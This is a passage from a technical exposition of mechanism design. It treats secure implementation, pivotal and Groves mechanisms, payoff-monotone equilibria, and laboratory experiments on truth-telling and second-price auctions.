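Explicit labels changed behaviour far more. With two messages, they reduced false claims by beginners by 45 percentage points, from 79.8 to 34.8 per cent (p < 0.001). With three messages, explicit labels and the blank option together reduced them by 40 points compared with the same baseline (p < 0.001). Only 4 of the 24 workers with two messages, and 4 of the 28 with three, reported "expert" in every round.

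The estimated effects below, on equilibrium play (in percentage points) and on the staffer's average payoff, are relative to the version with two messages and neutral labels.

| | Two messages, explicit | Three messages, neutral | Three messages, explicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workers' equilibrium | −39 | −11 | −38 |
| Truthful equilibrium | +36 | +8 | +28 |
| Staffer's payoff | +$0.90 | +$0.29 | +$0.77 |
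| Two workers' combined payoff | −$1.01 | −$0.21 | −$0.89 |

In the baseline, the staffer earned 3.27 dollars on average, and the two workers together earned 7.52. This is close to the 3 and 8 predicted in the workers' equilibrium and far from the 5 and 6 predicted under truthful reporting. Explicit wording with two messages raised the staffer's earnings a little less than half the way from 3 to 5. Hardly any money was lost, as expected, since a lie only transfers money between the players.

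Workers in the same session may influence one another, so Brown and colleagues also compared session averages, which gives only 14 observations. On this stricter test, the labels clearly affected how often beginners told the truth (p = 0.001), but the number of messages had no detectable effect (p = 0.78).

### What the experiment cannot separate

The two versions with two messages have the same payoffs and available choices, so concern for the staffer's or the co-worker's earnings cannot by itself explain the 45-point difference between them. The difference must come from the wording of the labels, which could have affected choices in several ways.

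One possibility is that people dislike making false statements, and there is plenty of independent evidence that they do. *Preferences for Truth-telling* (Abeler, Nosenzo and Raymond, 2019) combined data from 90 papers and more than 44,000 participants, who privately rolled a die or flipped a coin, reported the result and received more money for higher reports. On average they gave up about three quarters of what they could have gained by lying. This did not change when the possible gain rose from a few cents to 50 dollars, or when the task was repeated up to 60 times. The modest stakes and ten rounds of the workers' experiment are therefore not strong reasons to discount its result.

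People may also want to look honest, and the evidence in *Preferences for Truth-telling* suggests that this and wanting to be honest are the two main motives for telling the truth. In the die-rolling studies nobody could identify an individual liar from a single report, but in the workers' experiment the experimenters assigned the workers' types and could check each report against them. That experiment therefore can't separate the two motives. The difference matters because a designer who never learns participants' true types could rely on their wish to be honest but not on their wish to look honest.

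Explicit labels may also make beginners more aware that they are misleading the staffer. Elmshauser, Friedman and Jo (2025), in *Deception Aversion*, distinguish lying (misreporting the truth) from deceiving (causing someone to hold a false belief). They estimate that 30 per cent of their subjects were averse to deceiving others, and many of those subjects lied to avoid it. A beginner who chooses the "expert" message under a neutral label misleads the staffer just as much as one who claims expertise outright, but may not think of it that way. The labels could also have changed what workers expected of one another. A beginner who claims expertise only while others seem to do the same will stop if explicit wording makes cooperation look less likely.

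It is also unclear why beginners lied. The liar gains nothing directly, so beginners may have lied out of generosity towards the co-worker, in the hope that co-workers would return the favour, because they were indifferent between two equal payoffs, or because they were deliberately playing the workers' equilibrium. Generosity and hope for a return can make a beginner strictly prefer to lie, whereas a slight preference for honesty only breaks ties. This may be why more than a third of beginners' reports were still false with explicit labels and two messages, when any preference for honesty, however small, should have removed the lie if nothing else mattered.

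Earlier experiments on deception faced the same difficulty. Gibson and colleagues (2013), in *Preferences for truthfulness*, observe that aversion to lying and concern for other people's payoffs operated together in Uri Gneezy's experiment. López-Pérez and Spiegelman (2012), in *Why do people tell the truth?*, set out to isolate "pure lie aversion", a dislike of lying independent of other motives. Kartik and Hurkens, in *Would I Lie To You?*, argue that Gneezy's data fit a simple division into people who never lie and people who lie whenever they prefer the result. The workers do not fit this division. In the explicit version with two messages, if the four workers who always reported "expert" drew the beginner type as often as everyone else, they made only about half of the false reports, and the rest came from workers who sometimes admitted to being beginners.

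The weak effect of dominance also has at least two explanations. Beginners may not have noticed that the truth was safer, or they may have noticed and judged that 5 cents didn't matter. A clearer presentation could help in the first case, but only a larger expected loss would help in the second. An experiment could test this by having a computer leave the question blank in, say, a quarter of rounds, which would raise the expected cost of the lie to 50 cents. In Brown and colleagues' design, that cost depended on how often other subjects chose an option that was itself dominated, so subjects who avoided that option kept the cost low.

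## Bad equilibria when truth is the only dominant strategy

In the three-message version of Repullo's example, telling the truth is the only dominant action, but everyone claiming expertise is also an equilibrium. Bad equilibria can arise without the unusual third message. The pivotal mechanism, which Edward Clarke proposed in 1971 for deciding on public projects, has them even though people report only their own values.

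### A lamp that both neighbours want and neither gets

Gita and Hugo share a driveway and are deciding whether to install a lamp. Each reports a net value, which is what the lamp is worth to them minus their share of its cost. The net value is negative for someone who would rather do without the lamp. The rules are:

- If the two reports add up to zero or more, they install the lamp.
- A person whose report reverses the decision that the other's report alone would have produced pays a tax equal to the size of the other's report. The tax goes to an outsider.

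Suppose that Hugo reports r and that the lamp is worth v to Gita. If r is negative, she gets v + r with the lamp and 0 without it. If r is positive, she gets v with the lamp and −r without it. Either way, she gains v + r from having the lamp. If she reports v, they install the lamp exactly when v + r is at least zero, so telling the truth is a dominant action. It is her only dominant action, because any other report leads to the wrong decision for some r. For example, if Gita's value is 5 and she reports 3, they don't install the lamp when Hugo reports −4, and she loses 1.

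Now suppose the lamp is worth 5 to each of them. The table gives the results of two possible reports, with Gita's payoff first.

| | Hugo reports 5 | Hugo reports −6 |
|---|---|---|
| **Gita reports 5** | Lamp: 5, 5 | No lamp: 0, −5 |
| **Gita reports −6** | No lamp: −5, 0 | No lamp: 0, 0 |

If both report −6, they don't get the lamp, though both want it, and this is an equilibrium. Gita could get the lamp only by reporting at least 6, and she would then pay a tax of 6 for something worth 5 to her. Reporting her true value would still leave her with 0. Hugo is in the same position.

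The pair can also be better off in the bad equilibrium than when both are truthful. Suppose Hugo dislikes the light and his value is −4. If both are truthful, they install the lamp, Gita pays a tax of 4 and keeps 1, and Hugo loses 4. If Gita reports 0 and Hugo reports −8, there is no lamp and no tax, and both get 0. Gita would have to pay 8 to get the lamp, and Hugo already has the outcome he wants. The decision is wrong, since the lamp is worth 1 to the two of them together, but avoiding the tax leaves them jointly better off by 3. *Secure Implementation* (Saijo, Sjöström and Yamato, 2003) uses the same values and shows that the Nash equilibria, good and bad, fill about half of the plane of possible reports.

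### Secure implementation

Repullo's remedy was to stop relying on dominant actions and to require every Nash equilibrium to give the desired outcome. Saijo, Sjöström and Yamato (2007), in *Secure implementation*, agree that bad equilibria are a problem, but they want to keep dominant actions as well. Without them, people have to predict what others will do, and they may fail to reach any equilibrium. A mechanism therefore securely implements a social choice function f if, for every combination of types,

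- at least one equilibrium in dominant actions gives the outcome that f prescribes, and
- every Nash equilibrium gives that outcome.

A function can be securely implemented exactly when it is strategy-proof and has what Saijo and colleagues call the rectangular property. Let t be the true types and r the reports. The property requires that

if w(f(r), tᵢ) = w(f(tᵢ, r₋ᵢ), tᵢ) for every person i, then f(r) = f(t),

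where r₋ᵢ stands for the reports of everyone except i. In words, if nobody would gain or lose by switching alone from their report to the truth, then the reports must already lead to the right outcome.

Under a strategy-proof rule, the truth is always a best response, so a false report is a best response exactly when it does as well as the truth. The "if" part of the rectangular property therefore holds exactly when the reports r are a Nash equilibrium of the direct mechanism. The property gets its name from the two-person case, where the combinations of true and false reports form the corners of a rectangle, as in the lamp table. When Hugo reports −6, Gita gets 0 from either report, and the same is true for Hugo when Gita reports −6. The property would then require the same outcome when both report −6 as when both report 5, but there is a lamp only in the second case.

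The designer cannot avoid the requirement by adding messages. Saijo and colleagues prove that if any mechanism securely implements a function, the direct mechanism does too.

#### Two ways to fail

Saijo and colleagues split the rectangular property into two conditions. One is non-bossiness, which means that nobody can change the outcome without changing their own payoff. The pivotal mechanism is bossy. If Hugo reports −6 and Gita switches from −6 to 5, she still gets 0, but Hugo now pays a tax of 5. To see why the rectangular property implies non-bossiness, suppose only one person misreports. Everyone else is already truthful, so if the misreport doesn't change that person's payoff, the property requires that it not change the outcome either.

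The other condition, the outcome-rectangular property, requires that if no single person would change the outcome by switching from their report in r to their type in t, then everyone switching together doesn't change it either. The majority vote in which three people elect the candidate nobody wants violates this condition, because no voter can change the result alone but all three together can. But the vote is not bossy, because a voter who changes the winner also changes their own payoff.

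Non-bossiness and the outcome-rectangular property together give the rectangular property. Under non-bossiness, if one person's switch to the truth would not change their own payoff, it would not change the outcome either. If no single person's switch changes the outcome, the outcome-rectangular property ensures that the outcome also stays the same when everyone switches.

A weaker condition, weak non-bossiness, allows a lie to change the outcome without lowering the liar's payoff, provided that the same lie changes the liar's payoff for some other reports by the other agents. Saijo and colleagues prove that a direct mechanism fully implements its rule in dominant strategies if and only if the rule is strategy-proof and weakly non-bossy. Gita's report of −6 meets the condition because it lowers her payoff by 5 if Hugo reports 0. In Repullo's example, a beginner's claim to be an expert violates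 it because the claim never lowers the beginner's payoff.

A rule with the rectangular property also works when people don't know one another's types. Every equilibrium of the direct mechanism gives the right outcome in all cases that everyone considers possible, whatever priors people hold and even if those priors differ. The designer therefore doesn't need to know what participants believe. Velez and Brown confirm the characterisation for equilibria in which people randomise.

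### Rules that pass

The pivotal mechanism is a Groves mechanism, also called a Vickrey–Clarke–Groves mechanism. In these mechanisms, the designer chooses the decision with the highest total reported value. Each person receives the sum of the values that the others reported for that decision, plus an amount that does not depend on the person's own report. Whether a Groves mechanism is secure depends largely on the decision and on people's preferences.

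Suppose that two people who share an office are choosing a temperature. Each has single-peaked preferences, meaning that they have a favourite temperature and are worse off the further the room is from it. Let each person's loss be the squared distance from their favourite. The temperature that minimises the total reported loss is the average of the two reported favourites. In the simplest Groves mechanism, each person also pays the loss that the other person's report implies. Someone whose true favourite is p, who reports a when the other reports b, then has a total loss of

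((a + b)/2 − p)² + ((a + b)/2 − b)² = [(a − p)² + (b − p)²]/2.

Only the term (a − p)² depends on the person's own report, so a report that is off by k degrees lowers their payoff by k²/2 whatever the other person does. Telling the truth is therefore strictly dominant, and there is only one equilibrium. Every change in a reported temperature changes the temperature of the room, whereas many of Gita's reports lead to the same decision about the lamp.

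A secure mechanism does not have to make truth-telling strictly dominant. In an example from Saijo and colleagues, people divide a cake. A share y is worth v ln(1 + y) to a person of type v, types range from 1 to 1.9, and each person receives money equal to the reported value of the others' shares. If three people have types 1, 1.9 and 1.9, the first gets no cake. They would also get none if they reported 1.1, so this small lie would not change their payoff. It would not change anyone else's share or payment either, and the mechanism is secure.

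If types range from 1 to 4, the same mechanism has bad equilibria. Two people of type 2 should each get half the cake. Suppose they report 4 and 1, so that one gets all of it. If either switches to the truth, the shares and that person's payment stay the same, so the false reports are an equilibrium.

Serial dictatorship also passes. People take turns in a fixed order, and each gets their favourite among the objects that are left. In any equilibrium of the direct mechanism, the first person gets their favourite object, because no report by anyone else can prevent it. The second person then gets their favourite of the remaining objects, and the same reasoning applies to everyone after them, so there is only one equilibrium outcome.

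### Rules that fail

The second-price auction is bossy because a losing bidder can change the price the winner pays without changing their own payoff. The item can also go to a bidder who doesn't value it most, as in the equilibrium where Dan outbids Carla.

Deferred acceptance, the method for assigning pupils to schools mentioned earlier, is bossy as well. Pupils apply to their favourite school, each school provisionally keeps the applicants it ranks highest, and rejected pupils apply to their next choice until nobody is rejected. Suppose that there are three schools with one place each:

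- Ivo wants North, then South.
- Jana wants South, then North.
- Kai wants South, then West.
- South ranks Ivo first, Kai second and Jana third, and North ranks Jana above Ivo.

If all three are truthful, South keeps Kai and rejects Jana, who then applies to North and displaces Ivo. Ivo applies to South and displaces Kai, who ends up at West. If Kai leaves South off his list, he still gets West, while Ivo and Jana get their favourites. Kai loses nothing by lying, so this is an equilibrium. Its outcome is not the intended one, because Jana has the place at South although Kai wants it and the school ranks him above her.

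Median voting and top trading cycles are not bossy, but both violate the outcome-rectangular property. In median voting, each person reports a favourite and the middle report wins. Suppose three office mates choose a temperature this way, without payments, and their favourites are 19, 21 and 23 degrees. If all three report 30, no one person can change the median, so 30 degrees is an equilibrium outcome, although all three would prefer 21. Any other temperature can be an equilibrium outcome in the same way.

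In top trading cycles, each owner points to their favorite house, and owners whose choices form a cycle trade houses. Velez and Brown consider two owners who each prefer the other's house. If both point to their own house, neither can bring about the trade by switching alone, so both keep their own houses.

Choosing a better rule within the same settings can't repair these failures. If people have single-peaked preferences and there are no payments, Saijo and colleagues prove that any securely implementable function is dictatorial, meaning that one person always gets their favourite among the outcomes that can occur. For yes-or-no projects, they prove that no securely implementable rule always makes the decision with the higher total value, whatever payments the designer uses. The proof generalises the lamp example. When a project should go ahead, two people can act as if their values were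 so low that neither could save the project by being truthful alone. Each then gets the same payoff from the truth as from the lie, because two dominant messages that lead to the same decision must carry the same payment. The lies are therefore an equilibrium in which the project doesn't go ahead.

A designer who accepts more than one outcome can do slightly better. Suppose each person can veto a project and there are no payments. The veto rule is secure if the designer always accepts "no project" and accepts "project" only when it leaves nobody worse off. But the designer must then accept no project even when everybody wants one.

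#### Is the requirement too strong?

Velez and Brown consider secure implementation often too restrictive for practical settings, and Saijo (2004), in *Design Science*, concedes that secure mechanisms hardly exist. Their rarity alone is not an objection, since it could mean that most mechanisms are unsafe. The more serious criticism is that secure implementation treats all Nash equilibria alike, however unlikely people are to play them. The two house owners fail to trade only if each is sure that the other will not point to their house. Even a slight doubt would give them a reason to point to the house they prefer. We would need a theory of how people make mistakes to predict whether the same doubt would lead a losing bidder in an auction to change their bid.

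Saijo and colleagues defend secure implementation as a benchmark. They argue that if secure mechanisms fail in the laboratory, few other mechanisms can be expected to work, and that comparing them with other mechanisms may show why the others fail when secure ones succeed.

### A secure and an insecure mechanism in the laboratory

Cason, Saijo and colleagues (2006), in *Secure Implementation Experiments*, compared a pivotal mechanism with a secure Groves mechanism. Two members of the team, Saijo and Yamato (2007), describe the design and results in detail in *セキュア遂行* ("Secure Implementation"). The researchers ran one session of each mechanism in Tokyo in 1998 and one of each at Purdue University in Indiana in 2003, with 20 subjects per session and 80 in total. Subjects faced a new opponent in each round, for eight rounds in Tokyo and ten at Purdue, which made 180 pairs for each mechanism.

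Earlier experiments suggested that the rules of the pivotal mechanism confuse people. Saijo and Yamato cite a study by Toshiji Kawagoe and Toru Mori in which fewer than 20 per cent of subjects reported truthfully when they saw only the rules, but nearly half did when they also saw payoff tables. Cason and colleagues therefore replaced the rules with a table showing each subject's own payoffs for every combination of two numbers from 1 to 25. Each subject then chose a number.

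In the pivotal sessions, one person in each pair valued a project at −6 and the other valued it at 8, so the project should have gone ahead. The 25 numbers stood for reports from −22 to 2 for the first person and from −4 to 20 for the second. Because reports were whole numbers, each person had two dominant numbers, which for the second person stood for reports of 7 and 8. In the secure sessions, preferences were single-peaked, as in the temperature example, with favourites of 12 and 17, and each person had one dominant number. Truthful play earned each person about 210 points in both mechanisms.

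| | Pivotal mechanism | Secure mechanism |
|---|---|---|
| Subjects | 40 | 40 |
| Pairs observed | 180 | 180 |
| Nash equilibria among the 625 pairs of numbers | 327 | 1 |
| Of these, with the wrong decision | 165 | 0 |
| Pairs in which both chose a dominant number | 90 (50%) | 146 (81%) |
| Pairs in another equilibrium, right decision | 60 | – |
| Pairs in another equilibrium, wrong decision | 1 | – |
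| Pairs not in equilibrium | 29 | 34 |

These are rates for pairs. If each person in a pair was equally likely to choose a dominant number, independently of the other, the individual rates were about 71 and 90 per cent. Random choices would have produced dominant pairs more often under the pivotal mechanism, where 4 of the 625 pairs of numbers are dominant for both players, compared with 1 under the secure mechanism. More pairs chose dominant numbers under the secure mechanism in eight of the ten rounds, and the difference was significant at the 5 per cent level in six of those rounds and at the 10 per cent level in the other two.

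#### Did the bad equilibria cause the difference?

The experiment shows that people were more likely to play dominant actions in the secure mechanism than in the pivotal one. Saijo took it to show that the secure mechanism works and the pivotal one does not. It provides much less support for the idea that bad equilibria led people to choose other actions in the pivotal mechanism.

Only one of the 180 pairs was in a bad equilibrium. A bad equilibrium required the person with value −6 to report −8 or less and the person with value 8 to report 6 or less, so one person choosing a dominant number was enough to prevent it. In 90 pairs, the two people did not both choose dominant numbers. If these pairs had been spread evenly over all such combinations, about 24 would have been in a bad equilibrium and 23 in a good one, but the actual numbers were 1 and 60. The project failed in 30 pairs, 29 of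 which were not in equilibrium. In each of those 29, one person gave up at least 14 points by not choosing a best response.

Saijo and Yamato acknowledge this, noting that about nine pairs in ten were in some Nash equilibrium in the later rounds. They conclude that, judged by these data, the pivotal mechanism succeeded at Nash implementation. The two mechanisms also look similar by the designer's standard. The pivotal mechanism led to the right decision in 150 of 180 pairs, or 83 per cent, and the secure one led to the exact truthful outcome in 81 per cent. However, an error of two units in one report moves the public good by one unit in the secure mechanism, while an error in the pivotal mechanism can stop the project altogether.

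A simpler explanation for the difference is that many lies in the pivotal mechanism do as well as the truth against a wide range of opposing reports, so people find it hard to see why the truth is special. Kawagoe and Mori proposed this for earlier experiments, as *The pivotal mechanism revisited* recounts. If the opponent chose a dominant number, the person with value −6 had 10 or 11 equally good numbers and the person with value 8 had 14 or 15. Two people who each picked at random among these would both have chosen a dominant number at most about 3 per cent of the time. Half of the pairs did so, which suggests that many people recognised the dominant numbers or at least preferred them. If people instead choose a lie that does as well as the truth, they end up in the good equilibria.

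The secure payoff table was also easier to read. A person's best number was the same whatever the opponent chose, and payoffs fell on both sides of it. The pivotal table had only two different payoffs for each number the opponent might choose, so a person saw long runs of identical payoffs and had to compare many cases to find a number that was always among the best.

The size of the losses does not explain the difference as easily. In the secure mechanism, an error of k units lowered a subject's payoff by about 0.36k² points before rounding, so being three units off lost only about 3 points out of 210. In the pivotal mechanism, a lie usually did not lower the payoff, but when it did, the loss was at least 14 points. Subjects in the secure sessions found the exact best number even though a near miss would have lost them little. This suggests that the size of the loss mattered less than the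 fact that every sizeable error caused one, and that subjects could see it in the table.

Pairs also had different reasons to depart from the truth in the two mechanisms. In many bad equilibria of the pivotal mechanism, the person with value −6 earned 294 points and the other earned 182, for a total of 476, compared with 420 when both reported truthfully. In the secure mechanism, reports of 14 and 15 would have earned each person about 214 points instead of 210. Subjects could hardly have planned for either outcome, because the researchers did not tell them there were two types of player, and the near absence of bad equilibria suggests that they did not try.

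The experiment cannot separate the effect of free lies from that of bad equilibria, because the pivotal mechanism had both and the secure one had neither, apart from small rounding effects. A secure mechanism with free lies, as in the cake example, could separate them. There, someone with a low value gets nothing and can misreport without consequence, yet there are no bad equilibria. If people in that position reported truthfully as rarely as subjects in the pivotal sessions, free lies would be the likely cause, and security would not have helped. A new experiment would also need more sessions, since two for each mechanism are too few to tell whether groups of subjects behaved differently for other reasons.

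## Which bad equilibria noisy players can reach

A mechanism fails secure implementation if it has any bad Nash equilibrium, even one in which two house owners refuse a trade that both want. Undominated Nash implementation excludes every equilibrium in weakly dominated actions, although beginners in Brown and colleagues' experiment told a weakly dominated lie 68 per cent of the time. A middle position counts only the equilibria that people could come close to if they made mistakes but chose better actions more often than worse ones.

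Velez and Brown (2020), in *Empirical strategy-proofness*, refine Nash equilibrium by starting from a regularity in how people play and asking which equilibria are compatible with it. Theorists usually start from an equilibrium that looks implausible in some game and look for a property that excludes it. Velez and Brown develop their idea further in the November 2026 revision of the paper.

### Better actions more often

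Let σ(a) be the probability with which a player chooses action a, and U(a) its expected payoff given what the others actually do, mistakes included. Play is payoff-monotone if, for every player and every two actions a and b,

σ(a) > σ(b) only if U(a) > U(b).

A player therefore chooses action a at least as often as action b whenever a is at least as good, and so chooses equally good actions equally often. The condition restricts only the order of the probabilities, so a player can satisfy it by picking the better of two actions 51 per cent of the time or 99 per cent of the time.

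An approximate payoff-monotone equilibrium (APME) is a Nash equilibrium that is the limit of a sequence of payoff-monotone strategy combinations. Earlier papers by Velez and Brown use the closely related term empirical equilibrium. Every finite game has at least one APME, because every proper equilibrium is an APME.

In the key game, if Ana is certain to carry her key, every strategy is a best response for Ben. If she forgets it one time in a hundred, carrying a key gives Ben a higher payoff than leaving it, so he must carry his at least half the time. This remains true however rarely she forgets. If she never forgets, his two actions give him the same payoff, and he must choose them equally often. Noisy players therefore can't approach the equilibrium in which Ben always leaves his key, but they can approach one in which he leaves it half the time. Trembling-hand perfection would require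 him always to carry it.

The reasoning works in any game. If a weakly dominates b, then U(a) ≥ U(b) whatever the others do, so σ(a) ≥ σ(b) at every step of the sequence and also in the limit. Two facts follow for every APME:

- A weakly dominated action is never more likely than the action that dominates it, so its probability is at most one half.
- A dominant action is at least as likely as any other, so a player with m actions chooses it with probability at least 1/m.

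An APME can thus include dominated actions, but some equilibria without dominated actions are not APMEs. In the arms game with the option to strike first, the equilibrium in which both countries disarm is perfect but not proper, and it is an APME. Suppose each country arms by mistake with probability 0.003 and strikes by mistake with probability 0.002. Arming instead of disarming gains an expected 0.003 from the other country's mistaken arming and loses an expected 0.004 from its mistaken strikes. Disarming is therefore best, arming is second and striking is far worse, the same order as their probabilities. If a strike hurt an armed country by only 1 more than a disarmed one, instead of 2, the equilibrium would not be an APME. Countries arm at least as often as they strike, so arming would be at least as good as disarming. Velez and Brown use a game with the same structure to argue that the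 size of the possible loss should affect which equilibria we expect, whereas this equilibrium is perfect but not proper whatever the size of the loss.

### The link to quantal response

Experimental economists often describe noisy play with a quantal response function, which turns expected payoffs into choice probabilities. The most common is the logit function,

σ(a) = exp(βU(a)) / Σ exp(βU(b)), summed over every action b.

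At β = 0 the player chooses at random, and as β grows the player comes closer to always choosing a best response. In a quantal response equilibrium, every player responds in this way to the others' noisy choices. *Endogenous Barriers to Learning* (2023) interprets β as a measure of experience, since players who have learned little misjudge which action is best.

The logit function is one of many regular response functions. A regular function gives every action positive probability, varies continuously with payoffs, makes an action more likely when its payoff rises, and makes better actions more likely than worse ones. The last condition ensures that every regular quantal response equilibrium is payoff-monotone. Velez and Brown prove that the APMEs of a game are exactly the limits of these equilibria as players approach payoff maximisation.

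One half of the proof uses a model in which precision is costly. A player pays f(σ(a)) for each action a, where the cost function f is convex and goes to infinity as a probability goes to zero, so it is costly to avoid an action completely. The player's best choice of probabilities satisfies

U(a) − U(b) = f′(σ(a)) − f′(σ(b)).

The slope f′ is increasing, so better actions get higher probabilities. Conversely, if the probabilities are all positive and in the same order as the payoffs, some cost function produces them exactly, because we can always draw an increasing f′ through the values that the equation requires.

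The logit function is less flexible. When some player has at least three actions, Velez and Brown can construct payoffs with an APME that no sequence of logit equilibria approaches. Play can therefore approach an equilibrium while the estimated β does not rise. *The paradox of monotone structural QRE* (2019) therefore argues for basing the refinement on payoff monotonicity alone, without the extra restrictions of a particular model of noise.

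### Two owners and two bidders

In top trading cycles, two owners who want each other's houses have a bad equilibrium in which both point to their own. Noisy players cannot approach it. Pointing to the other's house is a dominant action, so in payoff-monotone play each owner does it at least half the time, and the other therefore gains strictly by doing the same. In the limit both must play best responses, so both point to the other's house with certainty. Velez and Brown show that this also holds when the owners have private preferences, because an owner who wants to trade has something to lose by refusing if the other might also want to trade.

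A second-price auction turns out differently. Suppose that the object is worth 10 to Carla and 5 to Dan, that both know this, and that they can bid only 0, 5 or 10, with a fair lottery to break ties. These are the payoffs from Velez and Brown's example, multiplied by ten, with Dan's first:

| | Carla bids 0 | Carla bids 5 | Carla bids 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Dan bids 0** | 2.5, 5 | 0, 10 | 0, 10 |
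| **Dan bids 5** | 5, 0 | 0, 2.5 | 0, 5 |
| **Dan bids 10** | 5, 0 | 0, 0 | −2.5, 0 |

Suppose that they play as follows:

| Bid | Dan's probability | Dan's expected payoff | Carla's probability | Carla's expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.49 | 0.025 | 0.01 | 2.45 |
| 5 | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.01 | 6.15 |
| 10 | 0.01 | −2.40 | 0.98 | 7.40 |

Neither player chooses any bid more often than a better one, so play is payoff-monotone. The same holds if we replace 0.01 with any smaller positive e, and 0.49 and 0.98 with 1/2 − e and 1 − 2e. In the limit as e goes to zero, Carla always bids 10, and Dan bids 0 half the time and 5 half the time. This is an equilibrium, since Dan loses either way. Carla still wins, but the seller receives 2.5 on average instead of 5.

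Noisy players can't reach the equilibrium in which Dan bids 10 and Carla bids 0. Carla's dominant bid is 10, so she chooses it at least a third of the time, and Dan would lose money by bidding 10 against it. Noisy players in this game can lower the seller's revenue, but they can't cause the wrong bidder to get the object.

Once the other players have almost stopped making mistakes, an owner who refuses to trade loses a good house, while a low bid by Dan barely reduces his own payoff and changes only what Carla pays. The mechanisms differ in this way because the trading rule is non-bossy and the auction rule is bossy.

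### When the direct mechanism works

Velez and Brown turn the comparison into a general theorem. Let f be a strategy-proof rule, and let people report their types directly. Telling the truth is a dominant action, so in every APME each type tells the truth with positive probability. Everyone therefore faces, with positive probability, the truthful reports of every combination of the others' types that they consider possible. A person of type t can keep reporting r only if

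w(f(r, s), t) = w(f(t, s), t) for every combination s of the others' types that t considers possible.

A lie that is costly against even one of these combinations disappears from the equilibrium. Two results build on this:

- Every APME of the direct mechanism gives the outcome f prescribes, under every prior, if and only if f is strategy-proof and non-bossy.
- The same is true under every interior prior if and only if f is strategy-proof and weakly non-bossy.

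The proof that non-bossiness is enough goes through the liars one at a time. Suppose three people have types t₁, t₂ and t₃ but sometimes report r₁, r₂ and r₃.

1. Person 1's lie must do as well as the truth against r₂ and r₃, since those reports occur. By non-bossiness it doesn't change the outcome, so f(r₁, r₂, r₃) = f(t₁, r₂, r₃).
2. Person 1 sometimes tells the truth, so person 2 sometimes faces t₁ and r₃. Person 2's lie must do as well as the truth there too, so f(t₁, r₂, r₃) = f(t₁, t₂, r₃).
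3. The same argument for person 3 gives f(t₁, t₂, r₃) = f(t₁, t₂, t₃).

Step 2 can fail in a Nash equilibrium, because person 1 might never tell the truth. Secure implementation therefore also requires the outcome-rectangular property, which few rules have.

For the converse, suppose that f is bossy: when the others are truthful and have particular types, some person can change the outcome by lying without changing their own payoff. Choose the prior that makes these types certain. Let the others play their dominant messages, apart from a small probability spread evenly over all messages, and let this person respond with the logit function at β = k. For each k, make the others' mistakes so rare that they change the person's expected payoffs by less than 1/k². The expected payoffs from the truth and the lie then differ by at most 2/k², so the ratio of their probabilities lies between exp(−2/k)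 and exp(2/k). This ratio goes to one as k grows, while the probability of any clearly worse message goes to zero. In the limit the person tells this lie as often as the truth, because the others' mistakes vanish faster than the person's sensitivity to small losses grows.

Interior priors simplify the proof because they make every combination of types possible. A lie therefore survives only if it never leaves the player worse off than the truth would, which makes it a dominant action too. Under weak non-bossiness, such a lie never changes the outcome. If a rule lacks this property, some dominant lie changes the outcome, and noisy players always tell it with positive probability.

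| Rule | Right outcome in every Nash equilibrium | In every APME, any prior | In every APME, interior priors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serial dictatorship | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Top trading cycles, median voting | No | Yes | Yes |
| Second-price auction, pivotal mechanism, deferred acceptance | No | No | Yes |
| Repullo's example | No | No | No |

The theorem removes several of the earlier bad equilibria. In payoff-monotone play, the three voters who elected the candidate nobody wants each vote for their favourite at least half the time, so every vote could be decisive. In the pivotal mechanism, the neighbours who both want the lamp can't end up without it, because each sometimes reports the truth and the other would then lose by blocking the lamp. But with known values, Hugo can still report −4 instead of 5. If Gita reports 5, they install the lamp anyway and she pays a tax of 4.

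With an interior prior, Kai could no longer leave South off his list of schools without risk. He lost nothing by leaving it off when he knew that Jana wanted South. But if she might prefer West, listing South would sometimes get him his favourite school, and he would give up that chance by leaving it off.

Most real situations lie between complete information and an interior prior, and the November 2026 version gives conditions for them. If someone has a lie that would change the outcome and would not make them worse off under any combination of types they consider possible, some APME gives the wrong outcome. The right outcome is guaranteed for a combination of types if each person's type is either non-bossy or faces a possible loss from every lie that could change the outcome. A designer therefore only needs participants to believe that each harmful lie could make them worse off, even if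 they rule out some other cases.

### Repullo's third message

Adding messages doesn't change these results, as long as every type still has a dominant message. Velez and Brown prove that if such a mechanism gives the right outcome in every APME, whether for all priors or for all interior priors, the direct mechanism does too. Repullo's rule is not weakly non-bossy, so the three-message version fails even under interior priors, although telling the truth is the only dominant action.

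Suppose that one worker always tells the truth, and so never leaves a blank. If the other worker is a beginner, all three of that beginner's messages give the same payoff. If the first worker sometimes leaves a blank by mistake, telling the truth becomes slightly better for the beginner, but this advantage shrinks to zero as the mistakes disappear. By the construction above, noisy players can approach an equilibrium in which the beginner sends each message a third of the time. The staffer then gets the wrong outcome in one third of the cases where that beginner faces an expert. When the beginner faces another beginner, the outcome is wrong in two thirds of cases, because a blank is then treated as "expert".

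However, noisy players cannot reach the equilibrium in which all workers claim to be experts. A beginner always gets the same payoff from leaving a blank as from lying, so payoff-monotone beginners do both equally often. If one worker's beginners sometimes lie, they also sometimes leave blanks, and a co-worker who might face them would lose money by lying. At most one of the two workers can therefore lie in equilibrium, and that worker's beginners lie at most a third of the time.

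The laboratory results of Brown and colleagues differ sharply from this. With neutral labels, beginners lied far more often than they told the truth or left a blank. This behavior is not payoff-monotone in money, since telling the truth had the highest expected payoff. Workers who care about each other's earnings could still be payoff-monotone in what they value, but they would then be playing a different game from Repullo's.

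The model's predictions also depend on how many messages lead to each outcome. Velez and Brown give an example in which a person is indifferent between two outcomes, and the designer offers k messages that lead to the outcome the other person prefers and one message that leads to the other. Payoff-monotone players choose all the messages equally often, so the preferred outcome occurs with probability k/(k + 1). In the model, staffers could likewise make beginners more honest by adding nine more buttons for "beginner". It is doubtful that real people would respond this way.

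### An auction with private and with known values

James Andreoni, Yeon-Koo Che and Jinwoo Kim ran an experiment in 2007 that suits the theory well because it varied only what bidders knew. Groups of four bid in second-price auctions over 30 rounds, with new groups each round. In every round they bid three times with the same values. They first knew only the distribution of the others' values (an interior prior), then had partial information, and finally knew all four values (complete information).

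Velez and Brown reanalysed the data. Bidders could choose among 201 bids, so random bidding would almost never have been truthful.

| | Private values | Known values |
|---|---|---|
| Truthful bids, all rounds | 68% | 51% |
| Last 25 rounds: | | |
| Highest-value bidder won and paid the second-highest value | 74.4% | 38.4% |
| A bidder with the highest value won | 97.2% | 91.6% |
| A bidder with the second-highest value set the price | 94.4% | 68.4% |
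| Average distance between price and second-highest value | 1.2 points | 8.7 points |

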